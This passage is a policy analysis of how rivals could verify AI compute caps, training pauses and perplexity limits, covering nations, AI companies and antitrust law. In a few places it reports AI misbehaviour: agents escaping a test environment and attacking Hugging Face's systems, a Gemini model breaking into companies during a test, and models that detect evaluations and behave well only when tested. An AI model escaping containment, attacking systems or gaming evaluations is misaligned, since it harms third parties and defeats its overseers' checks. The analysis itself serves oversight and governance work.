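A developer trying to cheat might also divide its chips among several sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using machines on different continents. Frontier systems have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and nobody has yet shown that the method works at that scale. If it does, a developer could spread 10,000 H100s over ten sites of about 1 MW each, none of which would stand out in overhead images. It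 could also rent machines from several cloud providers and keep each part of a training run below the size that providers must report.

Barnett suggests several responses, including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the cap on their size, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A rival country can't check the first two from outside, and the third requires help from internet companies in the country being checked. Without that country's consent, the rival would have to rely on its intelligence agencies.

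The simplest way to cheat is to use a known data centre. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. A developer could stop serving customers for an afternoon, complete a training run that the draft agreement bans, and then resume service, and the building would look much the same from above throughout.

### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

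A fixed cap on computation also weakens as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates of this improvement ranging from a factor of 3 a year, which Scher and colleagues use, to a factor of 60. To keep capability constant, a cap must fall by two-thirds every year at the lowest estimate and by more than 98 per cent at the highest.

The draft agreement's limit of sixteen H100s outside monitored sites would have to fall to about five chips after a year at the lower rate, or about a quarter of a chip at the higher rate, to give the same protection. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

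Algorithmic progress is sometimes sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A developer that secretly found a similar improvement could exceed the intended limit on capability while staying within the limit on computation.

These estimates come from years when researchers could experiment freely with a growing supply of chips. A strict cap might slow progress by leaving fewer chips for experiments, and Baker and colleagues suggest limiting experiments that use a lot of compute for this reason. But they doubt that anyone can indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading, and see verification mainly as a way to gain time to prepare defences. Rivals could instead limit a measured property of the finished model, such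 as how well it predicts text, but they would need a way to test it.

### The draft agreement's stages

In an appendix to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues describe how the United States and China might build up to the treaty in six stages. They call this a hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

In the first stage, the two leaders issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Both governments start tracking chips and researching ways to verify limits. In the second stage, they set up secure communication channels and exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, including the locations and capacities of their data centres. They also notify each other of major training runs. In the third stage, they negotiate limits and test ways to verify how each side uses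 its chips.

The limits take effect in the fourth stage. They include the thresholds of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP for training runs, and restrictions on research. Koopmanschap and Barten also list a ban on using more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training of an existing model. In the fifth stage, the governments work on the dangers of superintelligence, and in the sixth they put the solutions into practice. Scher and colleagues kept the same two main thresholds in the version they presented at a conference in 2026.

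This order lets the parties learn something about each other before they give up much. In the second stage, for example, each could compare the other's list of large data centres with its own satellite images. But the parties take on nearly all of their risk in the fourth stage. A government that planned to cheat could comply until then, because it would give up little by making a declaration and filing a few reports. The plan therefore depends on the third stage producing verification good enough to support a very large step, and both sides must consent to that verification.

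A second appendix explains how to phase in the registration and monitoring of chips, starting with the largest clusters.

| Deadline | Clusters covered | Time the smallest would need for a banned run | Usefulness of satellites to other countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days | High |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Some |
| Day 100 | Above 100 H100s | 117 days | None |
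| Year 2 | Above 16 H100s | 2 years | None |

Each deadline comes at about the time the smallest cluster it covers could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run, so owners have little chance to complete a banned run before monitoring starts. The schedule also covers most of the world's AI chips quickly, because a few sites hold most of them.

Starting with the largest clusters matches the step-size rule, under which the first steps should be the biggest. But the later steps are much harder to detect. From the tenth day on, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on inspections, sales records and interviews. A rival could check the first deadline fairly well without the other country's consent, but the second only in part.

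Scher and colleagues acknowledge that phasing gives states more opportunity to hide chips. Their draft forbids parties from splitting up clusters to avoid the rules, and it sends inspectors to the major data centres on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips. Rivals who won't admit inspectors can't use this safeguard, so a government with a cluster of 5,000 H100s could spend the first nine days distributing them among fifty containers.

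### A pause button in the hardware

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, first published in June 2025, proposes modifying chips to prevent forbidden training. Its "Compute Pause Button" combines hardware controls with chip tracking and legal controls on production and exports. Chips might have a tamper-proof ceiling on how much computation they can perform, or stop working unless they regularly receive a licence. The paper's example of an initial ceiling is 10²⁵ FLOP per training run, ten times the draft agreement's limit. Algorithmic progress would make up that tenfold difference in about 25 months at the lower rate and 7 months at the higher one.

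The two proposals also order their measures differently. The draft's stages begin with information and confidence-building, and add limits only after the parties have tested verification. The Pause Button starts with rules, enforces them through licences and hardware, and then uses audits to find violations that got through. The paper compares this to a tax system that withholds tax from wages first and audits returns later.

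Hardware controls would be very useful to rivals that can't observe each other's computations, because installing a compute cap is a task that a party can complete. The rivals could then retire uncontrolled chips and replace them with controlled ones in steps, much as they might scrap ships.

However, each party would have to trust that the ceiling was built into the other's chips. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can verify the complete structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. New controls would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips, and chips without them would keep working in the meantime. The parties would still need an institution they both trust to issue licences.

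Keeping the ceiling up to date would be another problem. The Pause Button paper proposes that a panel of experts regularly revise the ceiling, using tests of how much capability a given amount of computation can produce. In a bargain between rivals, every revision could reopen the negotiations.

### Which steps can go into a schedule

The following ratings are original. They assume that each side relies on satellites, public records and espionage, and that neither admits inspectors.

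| Step | Visibility | Reversibility | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declare chips and sites | High for large sites, low for the total | None, since the rival keeps the information | Low to moderate |
| Stop building large sites | High | High, though construction takes time | Low at first, rising each month |
| Retire chips by closing large sites | High for the closure, low for the chips | Low if the party destroys them | High, but divisible into steps |
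| Limit the size of training runs | Very low | Complete, within hours | High |
| Limit total use for research | Very low | Complete, within hours | High |

Stopping new construction is a good first step because neither side has to destroy anything, and either can resume building if it sees the other do so. A halt also keeps the problem from growing. Barnett expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold, and thinks widespread proliferation of AI hardware may be irreversible.

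The parties can then retire chips in stages, provided they measure each stage by something they can observe. Satellite images can't show how many chips a party destroys inside a building, but they can show that it has removed the cooling plant and substation. If the party moved the chips elsewhere, they would still need power, and hiding the chips from a 100 MW site would take something like a hundred 1 MW sites. To avoid uncertainty about whether chips were destroyed or moved, the parties could destroy them in front of each other's observers, which requires consent to a single visit but not to permanent inspection.

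Suppose two rivals agree to close 1,000 MW of large data centres each, and each has a 90 per cent chance of noticing if the other misses a closure. In the running example, each monthly step must be at least 73 per cent of the one before. Each party could close 274 MW in the first month, 199 MW in the second and 144 MW in the third, reaching 92 per cent of the total after eight months. Each party's exposure in the first month would be about 0.55.

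The twelfth step would be only about 8 MW, too small for satellites to detect reliably. The rivals could stop after the eleventh, when they would have closed 97 per cent. Parties are normally tempted to cheat on a known last step, but the ban on new large sites would continue. If one party skipped a closure, the other could respond by building again, so both would still have a reason to comply.

Better algorithms could offset much of the reduction in compute. After eight months, a party that had kept every promise would have 8 per cent of its computing capacity left. If algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 3 a year, the party could achieve about 16 per cent of what it could at the start. If efficiency improved by a factor of 60 a year, it could achieve 18 per cent more than at the start.

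A limit on research use, by contrast, would be unenforceable in the running example if espionage would reveal a breach in only one month out of twenty. That makes q 0.05, less than half the 0.105 that any schedule needs. An informant who raised q to 0.15 would make a schedule possible, but it would take more than nine years. By then, even the lower rate of algorithmic progress would have made each operation more than 20,000 times as productive. False alarms in 2 per cent of months would make the limit unenforceable again.

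The rivals could increase the penalty for cheating by agreeing that a breach of the research limit would also end the site closures and the construction ban. If the closures and the ban were together worth as much as the research limit, a cheater caught in the first month would lose 38 instead of 19. With q at 0.05, its expected loss would be 1.9, still slightly less than the 2 it saved by cheating. False alarms in 2 per cent of months would reduce the expected loss to about 0.8, and each one would end closures that both sides could see were being carried out. Rivals with such poor intelligence would do better to keep the visible and hidden limits in separate agreements.

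### Making limits on use easier to see

Sometimes rivals can replace a hidden limit with a visible one that costs more. Instead of promising to do less research, each could close some of its data centres. The closures would also reduce the service it sells to customers, so suppose they raise c from 2 to 2.5 and leave b at 3. The required q then rises from 0.105 to about 0.26, which satellites should easily achieve for large sites.

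But the closures might not reduce research at all. A developer that spends 40 per cent of its compute on research could close 60 per cent of its capacity, stop serving customers, and continue its experiments as before. Only closures above 60 per cent would guarantee a cut in its research. The loss of revenue may deter a company that depends on customers for its income, but a government could replace that revenue.

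The parties could also agree to install a few devices, such as sealed power meters or equipment that records traffic between chips, without fully opening their data centres. A device that raised q from 0.05 to 0.3 would help a lot, even if a skilled cheat could often defeat it. The parties would first have to agree on who makes the device, and each would have to be convinced that it wasn't also being used to steal secrets.

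Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic option in which both countries install kill switches that let either one permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. Each country's chips would in effect become hostages. Williamson's rule is that the holder of a good hostage should gain little by seizing it, but a country in an AI race would gain a great deal by destroying its rival's chips. It might therefore use the switch even if the rival had complied. Fear of retaliation might restrain it, but only if the rival could still retaliate after losing its clusters.

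### Whether large-scale cheating needs large facilities

Supporters of compute caps can reply that a rival doesn't have to detect every hidden chip, because a few wouldn't give anyone a decisive advantage. That would take a large facility, which they can argue satellites would find. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, although they don't completely rule it out.

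The reply works well for limits on ownership and power. If both sides have closed most of their large data centres, a secret site big enough to change the balance between them will probably stand out. The reply doesn't work for limits on use if large data centres remain open, because a cheat can use a facility that already exists for a lawful purpose.

Algorithmic progress weakens the reply further. The table below extends Scher and colleagues' training times to clusters of different sizes. The last two columns show how long it would be before each cluster could achieve in four months what 100,000 H100s can achieve in four months today.

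| Cluster | Approximate power | Computation in four months | At 3× a year | At 60× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 H100s | 130 MW | 10²⁷ FLOP | Now | Now |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.2 years | 13 months |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.3 years | 20 months |

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the ceiling in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, now needs a very large site to finish in four months. Satellites could remain useful for detecting a run of equal capability for about two years at the lower rate of progress, but might start to miss it after seven months at the higher rate. A cluster that fits in a shipping container can already reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

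How much better algorithms matter depends on what the cap is for. If the rivals want to preserve a balance between them, algorithms that both can use make one side's hidden cluster more capable, but also the other side's permitted chips. A secret site with 1 per cent of the rival's lawful computing power still has only 1 per cent after the algorithms improve. Large-scale cheating therefore still requires large facilities, unless one side keeps a major discovery to itself.

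If the cap is meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability, the other side's chips offer no such reassurance. A small hidden cluster will eventually be enough to reach that level, and the injured party will have less and less time to respond. Closing the site afterwards wouldn't undo the damage, because a model that took 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and Barnett doubts that anyone could prove to a rival that every copy had been deleted.

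## Pauses among AI companies

An AI company can pause and still keep all its chips, so its data centres may look the same from outside. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced pauses in 2026 and urged the rest of the industry to slow down. Both were subject to the same courts, but they had no contract with each other for a court to enforce, and neither could see what the other was training.

### From February to September 2026

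In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous models. It was an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to take stated precautions or stop if its model reaches some level of danger. A developer that keeps such a promise may have to stop while its rivals continue. Under the rewritten policy, Semafor reported, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

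Anthropic offered in June to slow down if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. If every company made such a pledge, they could all keep their word by doing nothing, since each would be waiting for the others. In July, employees of the frontier companies called for a coordinated slowdown in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, but they couldn't commit their employers to anything.

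OpenAI's first pause followed an accident that month. About 1,200 of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused both work on its next model, Astra, and reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Axios reported that the reinforcement learning pause lasted two weeks and covered only training meant for deployment. OpenAI was repairing its own safeguards and didn't ask rivals to do anything in return.

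On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. He proposed that companies first give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits, and finally governments would seek agreement with non-democratic countries, including China.

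Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and supported giving evaluators access. OpenAI made the same commitment as Anthropic. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier models, endorsed Amodei's call. Admitting evaluators was the easiest part of the plan to match, because neither company had to slow down to do it.

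OpenAI paused again later in September, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models while it did safety and security work. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports OpenAI's claim that the pause hurt it competitively, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had safety concerns. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier.

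### OpenAI's proposal for a limit based on perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should judge how far each has got by comparing their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining. To test the result, they give the model text that it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the model's log-perplexity is

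−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n.

Researchers also call this the cross-entropy loss. A perfect predictor would score 0. A model that gave one token a probability of a half and the next a quarter would score (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this score, here about 2.8, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published its models' scores on code from its internal files. The figures below come from Pachocki's post, as reported by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. The middle column is an original calculation of the geometric average of the probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

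| Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | More such abilities, which OpenAI can't yet name |

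Pachocki proposed a shared limit, a score that developers would agree not to go below until they reached a safety milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow. This would be an if-then commitment among rivals, but OpenAI did not promise to stop at any particular score by itself. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes Pachocki as wanting an industry standard to specify the first limit.

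OpenAI published its own scores unconditionally, although this showed competitors where it stood. Microsoft responded by announcing that its MAI-2 Base model had scored 0.819 on the same test. The announcement, by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. OpenAI had let Microsoft use its test data. This small exchange followed the pattern Osgood recommended, in which one side takes a visible first step and the other reciprocates voluntarily. But Microsoft's model was well behind OpenAI's best, so its response is weak evidence that a closer rival would do the same.

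Anthropic may have had legal reasons not to reply immediately. It had sold shares to the public on 19 November, and Mowshowitz points out that its quiet period, during which companies limit what they say to investors, lasted until 14 December. Investors could also ask why such an important figure had not been in its prospectus.

Pachocki listed several weaknesses of the measure. Developers use different training and test data, a given score doesn't correspond to success at any particular task, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Letting a model reason at length before it answers also makes it more capable without changing its perplexity.

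Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one company's software splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Microsoft avoided this problem because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI. For comparisons with other companies, Suleyman suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead.

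Leaving out reasoning is a more serious problem for a limit. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores on OpenAI's graph. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of that progress. Since GPT-5.2, the scores have improved quickly again, and Pachocki thinks AI could discover many more improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027.

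### The announcements of 30 November

Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". But he described several steps that Anthropic had taken alone, including delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). An Associated Press story on WPXI's website reports that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

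Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It would resume when it was better at detecting misuse. When a new model advanced the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it for research on later models, though it could use it for safety work immediately. Amodei wanted Congress to require every frontier developer to wait similarly, for 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented the company's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

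On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes their argument that shared standards are essential to keep cautious developers from falling behind. They said OpenAI would keep publishing its perplexity scores and would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But the essay set no numerical threshold or timetable. It addressed Amodei's general argument but did not match Anthropic's delay, and OpenAI may have written it before seeing his essay.

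Google kept releasing models during these weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google as having seen early signs in September of AI improving itself. This put Google in a position to benefit, as an outsider, from others' restraint, although its releases don't show whether it had delayed any training. Anthropic also continued to release models, with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 coming out on 9 November.

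| Move | What it depended on | What outsiders could see | Known response from rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's February policy | Its lead over competitors | The text | None |
| Anthropic's June offer | Every rival slowing down | The offer | None |
| OpenAI's pauses, summer and September | Its own safety work | Announcements and a cancelled rollout | No matching pause |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Nothing | Published findings, with redactions | OpenAI made the same commitment |
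| OpenAI's perplexity scores | Nothing | The scores, but not the models or test data | Microsoft published a score |
| Pachocki's shared limits | Agreement among developers | The proposal | No agreement when he made it |
| Anthropic's training delay | Its own view of its progress | Its statements and prospectus | No matching delay |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Nothing | The announcement | No matching wait |

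The moves that led other companies to respond in kind all concerned information. No company is known to have slowed its training because another had done so.

### Could anyone confirm the delay?

*Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence for the plan and the change to it, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to proceed.

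One reply is that Anthropic had also described the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. It said there that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.) Investors can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Even the blog's sceptical author therefore believes that Anthropic changed its schedule. Anthropic also filed the prospectus before pretraining had been due to start, so it didn't invent the delay for the November essay.

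But the prospectus gave no dates, and the threat of a lawsuit protects rivals less than it protects investors. Suppose a company claimed to have delayed a model while secretly training it on schedule. When investors found out, they would learn that the company was further ahead than they had thought, which might well raise the share price. They would have little to sue for, but rivals that had slowed down in response to the claim would have lost ground. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also said in its prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", so it hadn't promised investors that it would go slowly.

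An evaluator inside the company could do better by reading the original training plan and checking the computers' records to see when the work began. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). So evaluators can produce findings that are unflattering to a company that says it wants to slow down. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz also reports in thezvi that companies weren't giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

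Rivals depend more on what an evaluator can tell them than on what it sees. Suppose an evaluator would notice 60 per cent of breaches within the month but could publish only a tenth of its findings. The detection probability q for a rival would then be 0.06, below the threshold of about 0.105 needed to deter cheating in the running example. If the evaluator could publish half, q would be 0.30, well above the 0.165 needed when false alarms occur in 2 per cent of months. A short public statement that pretraining had not begun by a certain date would be enough for this purpose and would reveal no technical secrets.

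Confirming the dates still wouldn't show what Anthropic had given up, because it might have delayed the model anyway if its security wasn't ready. In the earlier example of an opening pause, a six-week pause would show good faith only if the other side was quite likely to notice later cheating. That example also assumed a complete pause that the rival could see, whereas Anthropic continued to develop and sell other models during its delay.

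The cost is hard to judge from the stock market. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the company to its indexes at the close, which forced some funds to buy.

OpenAI's disclosure was easier to assess as a first move because outsiders saw all of it at once and OpenAI can't take it back. Outsiders still have to trust that OpenAI's numbers are right, and Microsoft's score doesn't confirm them because Microsoft tested its own model.

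### Pauses triggered by evaluations

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which rival developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work. They then study the danger and resume when they have met agreed safety thresholds. The paper considers arranging this through public pressure, a contract among developers, a single auditor for all of them, or a law.

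The scheme improves on ordinary if-then commitments because a developer that discovers a danger doesn't have to stop alone. But the others learn about the danger only if the developer or an auditor tells them. A developer that expects a failed test to halt its work has a reason to run less demanding tests or to interpret the results generously.

The incidents of 2026 show how slow voluntary notification can be. According to KTVU, Google disclosed on 18 September, only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that a Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. Other developers relying on that disclosure would have started pausing four months late. That is within the roughly eight-month delay allowed in the running example, but only if nobody can win the race in the meantime.

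Testing may also become less reliable. Pachocki expects models to get better at detecting evaluations, and a model that behaves well only during tests could pass one it should fail.

### Rules about releases and internal use

Outsiders can check a minimum interval between releases much more easily. If developers agreed to wait at least six months between frontier models, anyone could compare the release dates. The developers would first have to agree on what counts as a new model, since it isn't obvious whether Google's four Gemini 4 models should count as one release or four.

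But such a rule doesn't limit what a developer does with a model before releasing it. Suppose each new model requires 60 days of research at the developer's initial speed and makes later research 25 per cent faster. The first model takes 60 days, the second 48, the third 38 and the fourth 31, so the developer builds four models in about 177 days. Its research is then 2.4 times as fast as at the start. It can keep the first three models for internal use and release the fourth after six months, which complies fully with the rule without slowing its research at all.

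Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Such a hold delays sales and keeps the model from people who might misuse it, but it doesn't by itself prevent the company from using the model to develop the next one. The same is true of Anthropic's November pause in general releases.

The 14-day wait addresses this gap directly. How much it slows research depends on how useful the new model is, because the developer can keep working with the old one in the meantime. If the new model would make research s times as fast, w days of work with the old model accomplish as much as w/s days with the new one. The wait therefore delays the next model by

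w(1 − 1/s) days,

assuming that building the next model takes longer than the wait.

| How much the new model speeds up research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 4 times | 10.5 days | 45 days | 67.5 days |

By this arithmetic, Anthropic's voluntary wait sets it back only a few days per model unless the model greatly speeds up research. The wait matters more as automation improves, which fits Amodei's comparison of it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. But people outside the company can't see which model its researchers are using. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Amodei's essay doesn't describe anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a record of what the new model did. The company also decides what counts as safety work, and much of that work, such as building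 better tools for examining models, could also help capability research.

### What a loss limit would need

A limit on perplexity would apply to a model before its release, and even if the developer never released it. Developers can also roughly predict the final loss of a training run. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Developers could therefore declare a forecast before training, and an evaluator could compare it with the actual loss as the run progressed.

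However, rivals can't measure the loss of a model they can't run. A company under a limit would want to report a worse score than the true one, and could easily do so by submitting a copy of the model saved before training finished. An evaluator would have to test the model that the company's researchers actually used. It would also need its own test data, because OpenAI's current test consists of OpenAI's code and may favour models trained on similar material. Under a limit, any such advantage would make OpenAI reach the threshold before an equally capable rival.

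Release dates are the only one of these measures that outsiders can check on their own, but a rule based on them does not restrict research. Checking the others requires someone inside the company, so giving evaluators proper access and freedom to report matters more at this stage than choosing the best threshold.

### Antitrust law

American AI companies that agree to slow development may break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see such an agreement as competitors restricting their output. Courts treat an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output as illegal without weighing its benefits. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, they usually weigh its benefits to competition against the harm.

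Good intentions may not protect AI companies from antitrust liability. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding because it believed that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could reply that they would still compete on price and quality while limiting only certain hazardous work, but they couldn't be sure of winning. A statute on joint research offers them only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. Amodei acknowledged the problem in September and suggested that government mediation or antitrust waivers might be necessary.

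Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, not to separate decisions. If Anthropic delays a model for its own reasons, and OpenAI notices and independently decides to delay one too, neither has violated Section 1, even if each welcomes the other's restraint. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that parallel conduct alone isn't enough to support a claim of conspiracy.

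But companies can form an illegal agreement without signing a contract. In a 1939 case, a cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors, naming all of them in each letter, and asked them to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The Supreme Court found that the distributors had conspired, because each knew that the plan required the others' cooperation and took part. The Federal Trade Commission has also acted against companies for only inviting a rival to collude. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a public call with investors to signal terms for ending a price war with its only rival.

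This creates a conflict between making a promise credible and keeping it legally safe. A company that offers to slow down if its rivals do is telling them how to cooperate, and a plaintiff could present the offer as an invitation to collude. An unconditional delay is safer, but courts also look for conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone. If several rivals adopted costly pauses in turn, the cost that made each pause convincing could also count as evidence of an agreement. A company can reduce this risk by recording an independent reason for its delay, such as Anthropic's need to protect its weights.

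Embedded evaluators raise fewer problems, since each company can admit them without consulting the others. They could still raise one if a single organisation worked inside several companies and privately shared their plans with each other, because companies can also conspire through an intermediary. Publishing perplexity scores is also easier to defend than agreeing on a limit for them.

A law requiring every developer to wait would remove the need for an agreement between companies. Companies may generally lobby together for such a law without violating the Sherman Act, even if the law would restrict competition. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore jointly ask Congress for a 60-day waiting period, though agreeing to one between themselves would be legally risky.

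## A pause between the United States and China

Congress could make every American developer wait before using a new model for research, but it can't bind developers in China. For both countries to pause, their governments would have to agree. In December 2026, the two governments were still working out how to notify each other of accidents.

### What the two governments have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments then announced a channel for handling AI incidents, and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The governments also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which is due to meet next by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents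 would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, China's foreign ministry described the outcome much as the White House did, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

The November session was supposed to settle the details. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists the likely topics as how to define and grade serious risks, what to report and how quickly, and how to involve other countries. It does not list a compute cap or a pause. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. But in December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relayed a report that the status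 of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who were leading the talks, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the APEC summit in Shenzhen.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that they agreed AI should not launch major military action without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Compliance would also be hard to check, because nobody watching a missile launch from abroad can tell whether an officer chose the target. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes a broader claim but doesn't describe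 what the guardrails would restrict.

Neither government has publicly offered to cap its compute or pause development if the other does the same. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI. That same week, he told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

China hasn't offered to slow down either. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, a foreign ministry spokesman warned against fear-mongering and "vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory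 committee, later told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", but he would accept restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals. The two countries' views may be closest here, since Amodei wants to limit how fast AI can improve itself.

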